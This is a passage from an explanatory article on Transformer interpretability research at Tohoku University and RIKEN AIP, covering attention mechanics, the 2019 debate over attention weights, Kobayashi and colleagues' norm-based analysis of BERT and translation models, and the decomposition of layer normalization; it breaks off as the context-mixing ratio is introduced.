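# Transformer analysis and interpretability research at Tohoku University and RIKEN AIP

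## The research groups and the parts of a Transformer

A language model is a program that takes a text with a gap or an unfinished end and computes how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to come there. Almost all present language models are Transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Engineers choose the network's layout, but a training procedure sets its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's predictions. Nobody writes down the rules the trained network follows, so interpretability researchers try to work them out from the parameters and from the numbers the network computes while it runs.

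One Japanese line of this research took shape in 2020 at Tohoku University in Sendai and at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) of RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues published its first international paper, *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, that year. They said they did the work because Transformers worked very well and nobody had sufficiently explained why.

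### Two groups, largely the same people

The Tohoku NLP (natural language processing) Group is a joint group of four laboratories, according to FaiLab, Jun Suzuki's laboratory. FaiLab and the Sakaguchi-Inui Laboratory, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and Kentaro Inui share, are the two most relevant to work on Transformers. Neither is an interpretability laboratory in the narrow sense. The eight main themes on the Sakaguchi-Inui Laboratory's page, last changed in 2024, include machine translation, disaster information and robot dialogue, but not the analysis of neural networks. However, four of the seven main-conference papers that the Tohoku NLP Group announced for EMNLP 2026, a large NLP conference, appear from their titles to be about what goes on inside a model.

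Inui also directs the Natural Language Understanding Team at RIKEN AIP, with Benjamin Heinzerling as deputy. The team's postal address is "c/o Tohoku University". Besides Inui, RIKEN lists eleven research and technical staff, ten of whom also appear on the Tohoku NLP Group's *Members* page of October 2026. So do all thirteen of the team's part-time workers, most of whom are Tohoku graduate students. The heads of all four Tohoku laboratories also have posts in the RIKEN team. The same people therefore often write both Tohoku and RIKEN papers, and many papers list both institutions. On the 2020 paper, two of the four authors gave both.

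Seven researchers recur across the papers. None has a main job at Tohoku today, but several hold second posts through cross-appointments, often at the university's Center for Language AI Research. The center brings together AI researchers from several departments, according to its *Organization* page. The table is based on the group's and RIKEN's member lists and the personal pages of Kobayashi and Kuribayashi.

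| Name | Main post | At Tohoku | At RIKEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentaro Inui | Professor, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), Abu Dhabi | Professor | Director, Natural Language Understanding Team |
| Goro Kobayashi | Engineer, Preferred Networks (a Japanese AI company) | Visiting researcher | Part-time in Inui's team until March 2025 |
| Tatsuki Kuribayashi | Assistant professor, MBZUAI | Visiting researcher | Visiting scientist |
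| Sho Yokoi | Associate professor, National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics | Associate professor | Affiliation on talks in 2026 |
| Benjamin Heinzerling | RIKEN AIP | Specially appointed associate professor | Deputy director, Natural Language Understanding Team |
| Hakaze Cho | RIKEN AIP | Researcher | Special postdoctoral researcher |
| Hitomi Yanaka | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Specially appointed associate professor | Director, Explainable AI Team |

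Cho is almost certainly the "Yufeng Zhao" on RIKEN's list, since this name is the Chinese reading of the characters Cho uses to write the name in Japan.

Yanaka's group is the other RIKEN AIP team with a clear record of work on model internals. RIKEN's *Explainable AI Team* starts from how hard it is to explain how current AI systems understand the meaning of their input and draw inferences from it. Ryoma Kumon and Yanaka's paper "Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models" is at ACL 2026, another of the field's main conferences, according to an April announcement by the Tohoku NLP Group. The two teams also overlap in people. Gouki Minegishi, listed as a student trainee on RIKEN AIP's *Hitomi Yanaka* page, wrote a Japanese article on mechanistic interpretability with Cho and two others.

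### One layer, step by step

A Transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure but different parameters. BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, has twelve layers and was the first model that Kobayashi and colleagues examined. The notation below is close to theirs, and vectors are rows of numbers.

**Token vectors.** The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each:

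$$\boldsymbol{x}_i = \boldsymbol{e}(t_i) + \boldsymbol{p}_i$$

Here $\boldsymbol{e}(t_i)$ is a learned vector for the vocabulary entry $t_i$, and $\boldsymbol{p}_i$ is a learned vector for position $i$ in the text. In BERT-base, each vector has $d = 768$ numbers. BERT also adds a vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two passages. At this stage, the word "bank" gets the same $\boldsymbol{e}$ whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Each layer then updates the vectors, and a token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state.

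**Query, key and value.** Each layer has two blocks, and the first is attention. It consists of several heads that work side by side, twelve in BERT-base. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, with three matrices of its own:

$$\boldsymbol{q}(\boldsymbol{x}) = \boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W}^Q + \boldsymbol{b}^Q, \qquad \boldsymbol{k}(\boldsymbol{x}) = \boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W}^K + \boldsymbol{b}^K, \qquad \boldsymbol{v}(\boldsymbol{x}) = \boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W}^V + \boldsymbol{b}^V$$

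The query, key and value vectors each have $d' = 64$ numbers in BERT-base. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how strongly the head connects the two. The value of the second token is the information that the head passes to the first.

**The attention weight.** To update token $i$, the head multiplies its query with the key of every token $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

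$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(\boldsymbol{q}(\boldsymbol{x}_i)\,\boldsymbol{k}(\boldsymbol{x}_j)^\top / \sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(\boldsymbol{q}(\boldsymbol{x}_i)\,\boldsymbol{k}(\boldsymbol{x}_l)^\top / \sqrt{d'}\right)}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d'}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after that division, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the weights must add up to 1, a head has to distribute that total among the tokens even when none of them is useful.

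**The value and output matrices.** The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, sums the results, and uses a further matrix $\boldsymbol{W}^O$ to bring the sum back to the full 768 numbers:

$$\boldsymbol{y}_i = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, \boldsymbol{v}(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\right)\boldsymbol{W}^O$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and summing afterwards, so the matrix can move inside the brackets:

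$$\boldsymbol{y}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(\boldsymbol{x}_j), \qquad f(\boldsymbol{x}) = \left(\boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W}^V + \boldsymbol{b}^V\right)\boldsymbol{W}^O$$

The two lines are equivalent, but the second shows a head's output as a sum with one vector per input token. The 2020 paper starts from this form. The block adds up the outputs of its heads, plus a constant vector in most implementations. $\mathrm{ATTN}(\boldsymbol{x}_i)$ denotes the result for token $i$, with its dependence on the other tokens left implicit.

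**The residual connection.** The model does not throw away the old vector. It adds the block's output to it:

$$\boldsymbol{x}_i' = \boldsymbol{x}_i + \mathrm{ATTN}(\boldsymbol{x}_i)$$

A token's own content therefore reaches its new vector in two ways, directly through this addition and through attention, where the sum includes the term $j = i$.

**Layer normalization.** Repeated additions would let the vectors grow or drift, so the model rescales them:

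$$\mathrm{LN}(\boldsymbol{x}) = \frac{\boldsymbol{x} - m(\boldsymbol{x})}{s(\boldsymbol{x})} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

The mean $m(\boldsymbol{x})$ and the standard deviation $s(\boldsymbol{x})$ are computed over the 768 entries of a single vector. The learned vectors $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ then scale and shift each entry separately ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication).

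**The feed-forward network.** The second block of the layer treats every token by itself:

$$\mathrm{FF}(\boldsymbol{x}) = g\left(\boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W}_1 + \boldsymbol{b}_1\right)\boldsymbol{W}_2 + \boldsymbol{b}_2$$

In BERT-base, $\boldsymbol{W}_1$ widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers. The function $g$ then leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Each of the resulting 3,072 numbers is the activation of one neuron. $\boldsymbol{W}_2$ narrows the vector back to 768 numbers, and a second residual connection adds the block's output to its input.

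Attention is the only one of these parts that moves information from one token to another. The others process one vector at a time, though they can still strengthen or weaken what attention has brought in. The feed-forward network's output is also much harder to break down by token than attention's. Once a head has computed its weights, its output is a sum with one term for each token. Because of $g$, a feed-forward network's output for a sum of vectors generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each vector, so there is no equally obvious way to tell which part of the result came from which token.

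After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with the vector of every vocabulary entry and applies softmax again, this time to get a probability for each possible word. Researchers call this last part the prediction head, which is unrelated to attention heads.

### Masked and causal models

BERT is a masked language model. Its training procedure picks about 15 percent of the tokens, replaces most of them with a special mask token, and scores the model on restoring the originals. A token can use the words on both sides of it for this task, so every $\alpha_{i,j}$ can be above zero. BERT was also trained to tell whether two passages followed each other in the source.

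GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a causal language model: at each position it predicts the next token. It would learn nothing if it could look at the answer, so the designers forced all weights on later tokens to zero:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

In a causal model, the first token of a text can draw only on itself, while every later token can also draw on the first. Recent chat systems developed from causal models, which is one reason to be careful about applying findings on BERT to them.

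The original Transformer belongs to neither type because it has two stacks of layers, one that processes the source sentence and one that generates the translation. Some heads in the second stack use the same formulas but take their queries from the translation and their keys and values from the source.

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in where they normalize. BERT follows the original design and normalizes after each block, once the residual connection has added the old vector:

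$$\boldsymbol{x}' = \mathrm{LN}\left(\boldsymbol{x} + \mathrm{ATTN}(\boldsymbol{x})\right), \qquad \boldsymbol{x}'' = \mathrm{LN}\left(\boldsymbol{x}' + \mathrm{FF}(\boldsymbol{x}')\right)$$

GPT-2 normalizes only the copy of the vector that goes into the block:

$$\boldsymbol{x}' = \boldsymbol{x} + \mathrm{ATTN}\left(\mathrm{LN}(\boldsymbol{x})\right), \qquad \boldsymbol{x}'' = \boldsymbol{x}' + \mathrm{FF}\left(\mathrm{LN}(\boldsymbol{x}')\right)$$

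Engineers adopted the second arrangement mainly because it makes deep networks easier to train, but the choice also affects how to calculate where a vector came from. In GPT-2, the hidden state after the last layer is the starting vector plus what each block added, and the model normalizes that total only once, just before the prediction head. In BERT, every layer rescales the running total twice, including the token's own part, so an analysis that ignores normalization can get the proportions wrong.

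### Probes and interventions

The formulas define what the network computes but not what any of the numbers represent. Researchers have two basic ways of finding out, and the strength of the evidence depends on which one they use.

A probe is a small model trained on the hidden states of a large one. To learn whether the fourth layer of BERT encodes grammatical number, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the fourth-layer vectors of the nouns, and trains a simple classifier to tell singular from plural. If the classifier also succeeds on nouns that were not in its training data, the information is in the vectors. This doesn't show that BERT uses the information, because a hidden state can contain plenty that no later layer uses. A powerful enough probe may also compute the answer from other information in the vector.

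In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal value while the model runs and watches the output, which directly tests whether the model uses that value. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Patching replaces a value with one from a run on a different text. Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state. If the output changes in the expected way, the component has an effect on it, which no probe can show. But removing a head may put the model in a state that never arose in training, and the damage can then reflect that unusual state more than the head's normal function. Another component can also compensate for the missing head, making the head appear useless when it isn't.

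A poster from RIKEN AIP's Natural Language Understanding Team groups research questions by scale, from single neurons to hidden states to whole algorithms. Probes and interventions appear at all three scales.

### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

Compared with either method, attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them. There is one weight for each pair of tokens, the weights for each token add up to 1, and they are easy to show in a figure. By 2019, many papers used weight-based analysis, which means they displayed the weights and took the tokens with the largest ones to be those the model had relied on.

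Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace attacked it that year in "Attention is not Explanation". Their models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks were mostly text classification and question answering. They first compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they deleted the word, and the agreement was often weak. Then they shuffled the weights or searched for a very different set that left the prediction nearly the same, and for many texts they found one. They argued that if the model would have given the same answer with its attention on other words, the original weights can hardly be the reason for the answer. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith reached a milder conclusion the same year. They set weights to zero one after another to see when the decision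 flipped, and found that the size of a weight was a noisy guide to its effect.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied within months in "Attention is not not Explanation". They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights one text at a time, with the rest of the network frozen, so no trained model had produced those weights. They argued that a fair comparison required a whole model that gives the same predictions with systematically different weights. When they trained such models, the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones as a guide for a second, simpler network. They also found that on some of the datasets a model with equal weights for all words did about as well, which left little for attention to explain. Finally, they questioned Jain and Wallace's standard, because a decision can have more than one good explanation.

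The reply is right about the frozen networks and shows that the paper it criticizes proved less than its title claimed, but it does not show that weight-based analysis is sound. Both papers concentrate on the attention weights and cover the vectors they multiply in much less detail. Evidence from Transformers already suggested that the weights alone were not enough. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that heads in BERT give remarkably large weights to the separator token, a marker that ends each passage and has no meaning, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words.

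Kobayashi and colleagues attributed this to a simple oversight. Weight-based analysis had ignored the vectors that the weights multiply. A head sums the weighted vectors $\alpha_{i,j} f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)$, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5, the second adds a vector more than five times as long. This settles only part of the 2019 dispute. It shows exactly how much each token contributes to a head's output, but Jain and Wallace were asking why a model reached its decision, which also depends on everything that happens after the head.

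## Measuring attention by vector norms

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring not the attention weight but the length of the vector that a head adds to its sum. Most of the paper is about how much this change matters in trained models.

The idea appeared in three versions in 2020. 小林, 栗林 and colleagues (2020) presented *ベクトル⻑に基づく自己注意機構の解析* ("Analysis of self-attention based on vector length") in March at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. 小林 and 栗林 are Kobayashi and Kuribayashi in Japanese script, and Jun Suzuki is an additional author on this version. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) presented *Self-Attention is Not Only a Weight*, an English version about BERT alone, at ACL's student workshop in July. The full paper, which adds a translation experiment, followed at EMNLP in November.

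### What a head adds

The method starts from the form of a head's output that has one vector per input token:

$$\boldsymbol{y}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)$$

$$f(\boldsymbol{x}) = \left(\boldsymbol{x}\boldsymbol{W}^V + \boldsymbol{b}^V\right)\boldsymbol{W}^O$$

Nothing here is an approximation. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ belongs to a pair of tokens, whereas the vector $f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)$ depends on token $j$ alone, so it is the same for every token that draws on $j$. Norm-based analysis takes the contribution of token $j$ to the new vector of token $i$ to be

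$$\|\alpha_{i,j}\,f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\| = \alpha_{i,j}\,\|f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\|$$

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weight can move outside the bars because it is never negative. Weight-based analysis keeps only the first factor, which would be fine if all the vectors in a head had about the same length.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens and its vectors have two entries. Token A has a weight of 0.8 and the vector (0, 0.1), and token B has a weight of 0.2 and the vector (2, 0). The vectors' lengths are 0.1 and 2, so multiplying each by its weight gives contributions of 0.08 for A and 0.4 for B. The head's output is (0.4, 0.08), where the first entry comes from B and the second from A. A plot of the attention weights would make A look four times as important as B, although B supplies almost all of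 the output.

The method measures the length of each vector but ignores its direction. If two tokens contribute (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), each gets a score of 0.4 even though their contributions cancel out. The sum of the vectors is exact, but ranking tokens by length can mislead when their vectors point in opposite directions.

The same algebra works for all the heads of a layer together. For each input token, one adds up the vectors that the different heads contribute and then takes the length of the total:

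$$\left\|\sum_{h}\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,f^{h}(\boldsymbol{x}_j)\right\|$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads. Because the vectors are summed across heads before the length is taken, contributions from different heads can cancel each other, as they do in the model. Kobayashi and colleagues left out the constant vector that the layer adds at the end, because it does not depend on the other tokens. They also left out the residual connection and layer normalization, which they addressed a year later.

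### How much the lengths vary in BERT

Whether this matters depends on how much the vectors' lengths differ in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 sequences from English Wikipedia through BERT-base and recorded the weights and vectors in all 144 heads. Each sequence was two consecutive paragraphs, with the special token [CLS] at the start and a separator token, [SEP], after each paragraph. The sequences averaged 122 tokens, with a maximum of 128.

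They measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.22 across the heads, so a vector's length is typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for its head. The coefficient was highest, at 0.37, in the fourth head of layer 2, where lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The lowest coefficient for any head was 0.12.

The Japanese version gives 0.34 instead of 0.22, apparently because Kobayashi and colleagues pooled the vectors of all heads, which adds the differences between heads to those within each head. The lower figure is the relevant one, because a head adds up only its own vectors. A typical spread of 22 percent is moderate, and for many pairs of tokens the attention weight is still a fair guide to which contributes more. But the short vectors are not randomly distributed among the tokens.

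Most of the variation arises inside the head. The lengths of the input vectors $\boldsymbol{x}$ have a coefficient of variation of only 0.12, probably because layer normalization has just rescaled them. The transformation $f$ stretches some directions more than others. When Kobayashi and colleagues checked a randomly chosen head in each layer, the strongest stretch was always at least 1.8 times the weakest. A token's vector can therefore have a normal length before the transformation and a short one after it.

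### Why BERT gives so much weight to the separator

The separator token, [SEP], is the clearest case. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. If the weights were equal, a token that occurs twice among 128 would get about 1/64 of the attention.

They preferred the explanation that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op" (no operation), meaning that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to do. The tenth head in layer 8 fits this explanation well. In that head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The other explanation they considered was that [SEP] collects information about its whole passage for other heads to use. In that case, its own attention should be spread over the passage, but more than 90 percent of it went to the two [SEP]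 tokens.

As further evidence, Clark and colleagues computed how sensitive BERT's prediction error was to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, it had very little sensitivity to weights on [SEP]. They calculated this from gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes, rather than by altering the weights.

The lengths of the transformed vectors explain how a head can put 90 percent of its weight on a token and still do nothing, which had been unclear. Kobayashi and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector. (Spearman's coefficient compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.) When the weight on [SEP] is large, its vector tends to be short, so the two factors largely cancel out. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for commas and periods, but only −0.06 for all other tokens.

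This arrangement is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that when no token has useful information, a head can produce a small output only by putting its weight on a token whose vector is short. They compared such tokens to a trash can. Separators suit this role because they appear in every input and have almost no meaning of their own.

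In a hypothetical example where every ordinary word has a vector of length 5, about the average in BERT, a head that divides its weight among ordinary words can produce an output of length up to 5. If it moves 90 percent of the weight to a separator with a vector of length 0.5, the output can't be longer than 0.95.

The formula also explains Clark and colleagues' gradients. If one weight changes and the others stay fixed, the head's output changes at the rate

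$$\frac{\partial \boldsymbol{y}_i}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)$$

When $f(\boldsymbol{x}_j)$ is short, even a noticeable change in its weight barely changes the output, and so can barely change the prediction. The second finding therefore supplies a mechanism for the first, and the two are less independent than they look.

Kobayashi and colleagues totaled the contributions by type of token and found a pattern opposite to that of the weights. From layer 5 on, [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas together receive more than half of the attention weight, but ordinary tokens contribute far more when measured by vector length. An average sequence has about 109 ordinary tokens and only two separators, so the result does not mean that one separator contributes less than one ordinary word. Adding up lengths also favors the larger group, since vectors that partly cancel in the model still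 count in full. But the weights were totaled over the same groups, and the contrast between the two measures is real.

This finding supports the "no-op" reading only in part. Heavy attention to [SEP] brings in much less than the weights suggest, but Kobayashi and colleagues observed BERT without intervening in it, so they didn't show that training produced the short vectors for this purpose or that BERT would do worse without them. They suggested designing an attention mechanism that can take in almost nothing without needing a separator to absorb the weight. Later researchers studied similar tokens in causal models under the name "attention sinks".

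### Common words have shorter vectors

Separators, periods and commas are very frequent, so Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether BERT treats common words in general this way. Google had not released BERT's training data, so the researchers rebuilt it to count how often each word occurred. They then ranked the roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries from most to least frequent and averaged each token's weight and length over all heads.

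The correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. The researchers concluded that BERT reduces the influence of frequent words through the length of their vectors rather than through attention weights. This is plausible because a word like "the" gives little information about what is missing elsewhere in a sentence.

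A footnote in the paper qualifies the second half of that conclusion. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation is still 0.69 for lengths but rises to 0.28 for weights. The special tokens are frequent and have very large weights, which hides a mild tendency for rarer words in the rest of the vocabulary to get more weight. Lengths still follow frequency much more closely than weights do.

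### A test with a known answer: word alignment

It is hard to tell which measure is right about BERT, because nobody knows how much each token should contribute. Translation comes closer to having a known answer, because people can do word alignment by hand, matching words in the source sentence to the corresponding words in the translation. If a translation model's attention also links corresponding words, researchers can score those links against the human alignments.

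The usual score is the alignment error rate. Annotators mark some links between words as sure and others as merely possible. With $A$ for the links a method proposes, $S$ for the sure links and $P$ for all acceptable links, including the sure ones, the rate is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

The error rate is usually given in percent, and lower is better. For example, if the annotators marked ten links as sure and none as merely possible, a method that proposes ten links, eight of which match, has an error rate of 20%.

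Earlier alignment results for Transformers were poor. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, averaged all the attention weights between the two sentences of each German–English pair and got an error rate of 66.5. Two older statistical programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 on the same data. They estimate which words tend to translate which from a large collection of translated sentences. Neither has a neural network, and both use the complete sentences in each pair.

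Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English Transformers with six encoder layers, six decoder layers and four heads per layer. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the results. They fed in the human translation word by word, instead of the model's own output, and examined the attention heads that connect the English side to the German source. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or, in a second version, the one whose contribution vector had the largest norm.

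At each step, the model receives one English word as input and predicts the next, so the German word with the highest score could be linked to either. When the input was "a" and the next word was "student", Kobayashi and colleagues noticed that early layers tended to pick out "ein" ("a") and later layers "Schüler" ("student"). They tried both ways of assigning the links.

| Link goes to | Weights, best layer | Norms, best layer | Weights, mean of layers | Norms, mean of layers |
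|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word | 47.7 | 41.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Input word | 29.8 | 25.0 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The norms did better than the weights in every comparison. With links to the input word, the best layer by norms, layer 2, beat fast_align but not GIZA++. This layer also had the largest average contribution, so one could have chosen it without human alignments. The norm-based scores varied less between seeds too, with a standard deviation of 1.5 against 3.7 for the weights. In a second set of models, with eight heads per layer, the best layer scored 26.3 by norms and 38.7 by weights, again with links to the input word.

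The reason is similar to the one in BERT. Much of the attention weight goes to the token that marks the end of the German sentence, and that token's vector is short. Some of the advantage of norms may come from how the comparison treated this token. Kobayashi and colleagues kept it among the candidates and counted a word as unaligned when it scored highest, whereas they believed earlier studies had removed it. If it had been removed, the weight-based method would have linked those words to real words instead, and some of those links might have been correct.

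### Input words and output words

The choice of word affected the error rate much more than the choice of measure. Switching from the output word to the input word lowered the best layer's error rate by 17.9 points for weights and 16.4 for norms. Switching from weights to norms lowered it by 6.3 points for the output word and 4.8 for the input word.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, had already explained the problem with using attention to align the output word. The model computes its attention before the next word is chosen, when only the input word is known. If two translations are identical up to some point and then continue with words that correspond to different source words, the attention at that step is the same for both, so it can't be right for both. Kobayashi and colleagues added that the input word is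 also always correct in their experiment, because it comes from the human translation, while the model's next prediction may differ from that translation.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, independently arrived at the same one-step shift using only attention weights. Their error rate for German to English was 20.9, compared with 33.3 when they aligned with the output word. They also chose the layer without human alignments, by training a second model for the opposite direction and taking the pair of layers whose alignments agreed best.

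Chen and colleagues' 20.9 is better than the 25.0 that Kobayashi and colleagues got with norms. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues trained their own models, and even their alignments with the output word were far better than the corresponding 47.7. Still, their result weakens the case for norms in this task. Attention weights can yield good alignments when read at the right step and layer, so the poor results of earlier studies were mostly due to reading them at the wrong ones. The translation experiment does support the narrower claim that, within the same trained model, norms give better alignments than attention weights.

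With links to the input word, heads with larger average contributions tended to align better (the correlation between contribution size and error rate was −0.44). The head with the largest contributions had an error rate between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of the five models, but 77.5 in the fifth. With links to the output word, heads with larger contributions tended to align worse. The correlation was 0.56, and the head with the largest contributions had an error rate of 87.1. Kobayashi and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

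The definitions probably explain this. The size of a head's contributions doesn't depend on how one assigns the links afterwards, so both scores belong to the same head. If that head reliably finds the German word for the input word, assigning its choice to the output word shifts every link by one position, so a head that aligns very well under one rule must align very badly under the other. The definitions don't explain why the largest contributions are in heads that find the German word for the word the model has just received, when the model's task is to find the next one.

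### Effective attention and gradients

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed another correction to attention weights, starting from the observation that different sets of weights can give exactly the same output. In the simplest case, two tokens have the same transformed vector, so moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. In BERT-base this must happen in some form whenever a text has more than 64 tokens. The value vectors have 64 numbers, so all the transformed vectors of a head lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, and with more than 64 tokens some of them are combinations of others.

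Brunner and colleagues therefore split the weights into two parts. With $\boldsymbol{A}$ for the table of attention weights and $\boldsymbol{T}$ for the table whose rows are the transformed vectors,

$$\boldsymbol{A}\boldsymbol{T} = \left(\boldsymbol{A}^{\parallel} + \boldsymbol{A}^{\perp}\right)\boldsymbol{T} = \boldsymbol{A}^{\perp}\boldsymbol{T}$$

The first part, $\boldsymbol{A}^{\parallel}$, has no effect because its product with $\boldsymbol{T}$ is zero. They called the second part, $\boldsymbol{A}^{\perp}$, effective attention. If two tokens with the same vector have weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and no other combination cancels, each gets an effective weight of 0.3. On the same kind of Wikipedia text as Clark and colleagues used, effective attention had no peak on [SEP] in the middle layers. This is further evidence, from a different calculation, that the attention weight on [SEP] contributes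 little.

Kobayashi and colleagues saw two advantages in using norms rather than effective attention. First, norms work at any text length, while effective attention is normally identical to raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens. Second, effective attention removes only what cancels completely, so a token with a very short vector keeps its full weight if that vector is not a combination of others. If the contributions of three tokens add up to zero, however, effective attention can remove all three, while the norm measure counts each at its full length.

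Effective weights are also hard to interpret because they can be negative and may not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes a smaller part of the weights, so that the rest add up to 1. Brunner and colleagues had considered such a variant but were unsure how to interpret it, because the remaining weights can still include a part that doesn't affect the output.

Gradients, the other main alternative, measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues argued that gradient-based analysis has the same flaw as weight-based analysis. In the sum $b = \sum k\,a$, the gradient with respect to one $a$ is its factor $k$, regardless of the size of $a$, so a token with a large factor and a tiny vector would again look important. They acknowledged that real attention is not this simple, since changing an input also changes the weights.

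The argument applies only to methods that use the gradient alone. Ding and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the word's vector, so the vector's size also affects the result. They then averaged over several copies of the input with random noise added, because single gradients are erratic. Their error rate for German to English was 36.4. Kobayashi and colleagues reported that norms did better, but this holds only for the 25.0 they got with the input word. Ding and colleagues explained the output word, and for that task the best layer by norms had an error rate of 41.4, which is worse than the gradients' rate. Gradients also have an advantage on that task that no measure of a head's output can match, because they start from the probability of a particular word and trace it back through the whole network.

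## Extending the measurement to the whole Transformer layer

The 2020 measure covers only attention, but later steps in a layer can also change how much each input token contributes to the result. Kobayashi and the same three co-authors added these steps in two stages. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) covered the residual connection and the normalization that follow attention in BERT. *Feed-Forward Blocks Control Contextualization in Masked Language Models* (2023) covered the rest of the layer. A revised version, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2024), added two causal models and appeared at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

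### Splitting layer normalization

The residual connection is easy to include because it adds token $i$'s input vector to token $i$'s term in the sum. Layer normalization looks harder because it divides by a standard deviation, and standard deviations don't add when vectors are summed.

Let $\boldsymbol{y} = \sum_j \boldsymbol{y}_j$ be the vector that enters the normalization, with one part per input token. The mean causes no trouble, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The standard deviation $s(\boldsymbol{y})$ is a single number for the full vector. Once the model has run, that number is known, and dividing a sum by a known number is the same as dividing each part by it:

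$$\mathrm{LN}(\boldsymbol{y}) = \sum_j N(\boldsymbol{y}_j) + \boldsymbol{\beta}, \qquad N(\boldsymbol{z}) = \frac{\boldsymbol{z} - m(\boldsymbol{z})}{s(\boldsymbol{y})} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

Layer normalization subtracts each part's own mean but divides every part by the same $s(\boldsymbol{y})$. Kobayashi and colleagues left the constant $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ out of the comparison because it does not come from any token.

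Suppose $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is all ones, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is zero, and two tokens contribute (4, 2) and (1, −1). Their sum is (5, 1), which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so the normalized vector is (1, −1). Subtracting each contribution's own mean and dividing by 2 gives (0.5, −0.5) for both tokens, and these add up to the normalized vector. Dividing by each contribution's own standard deviation instead would give (1, −1) for both, making the total twice as large as it should be. The two tokens contribute equally after normalization, although the first vector was more than three times as long as the second before it. Most of the first vector's length came from a constant added to both entries, which normalization removes.

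The split is exact for a given run, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if a token were removed, because that would change $s(\boldsymbol{y})$ and therefore the size of every other part.

### The context-mixing ratio

With this rule, the output of BERT's attention block is again a sum with one vector per input token. Kobayashi and colleagues sorted the terms into two groups, one for the other tokens and one for the token itself:

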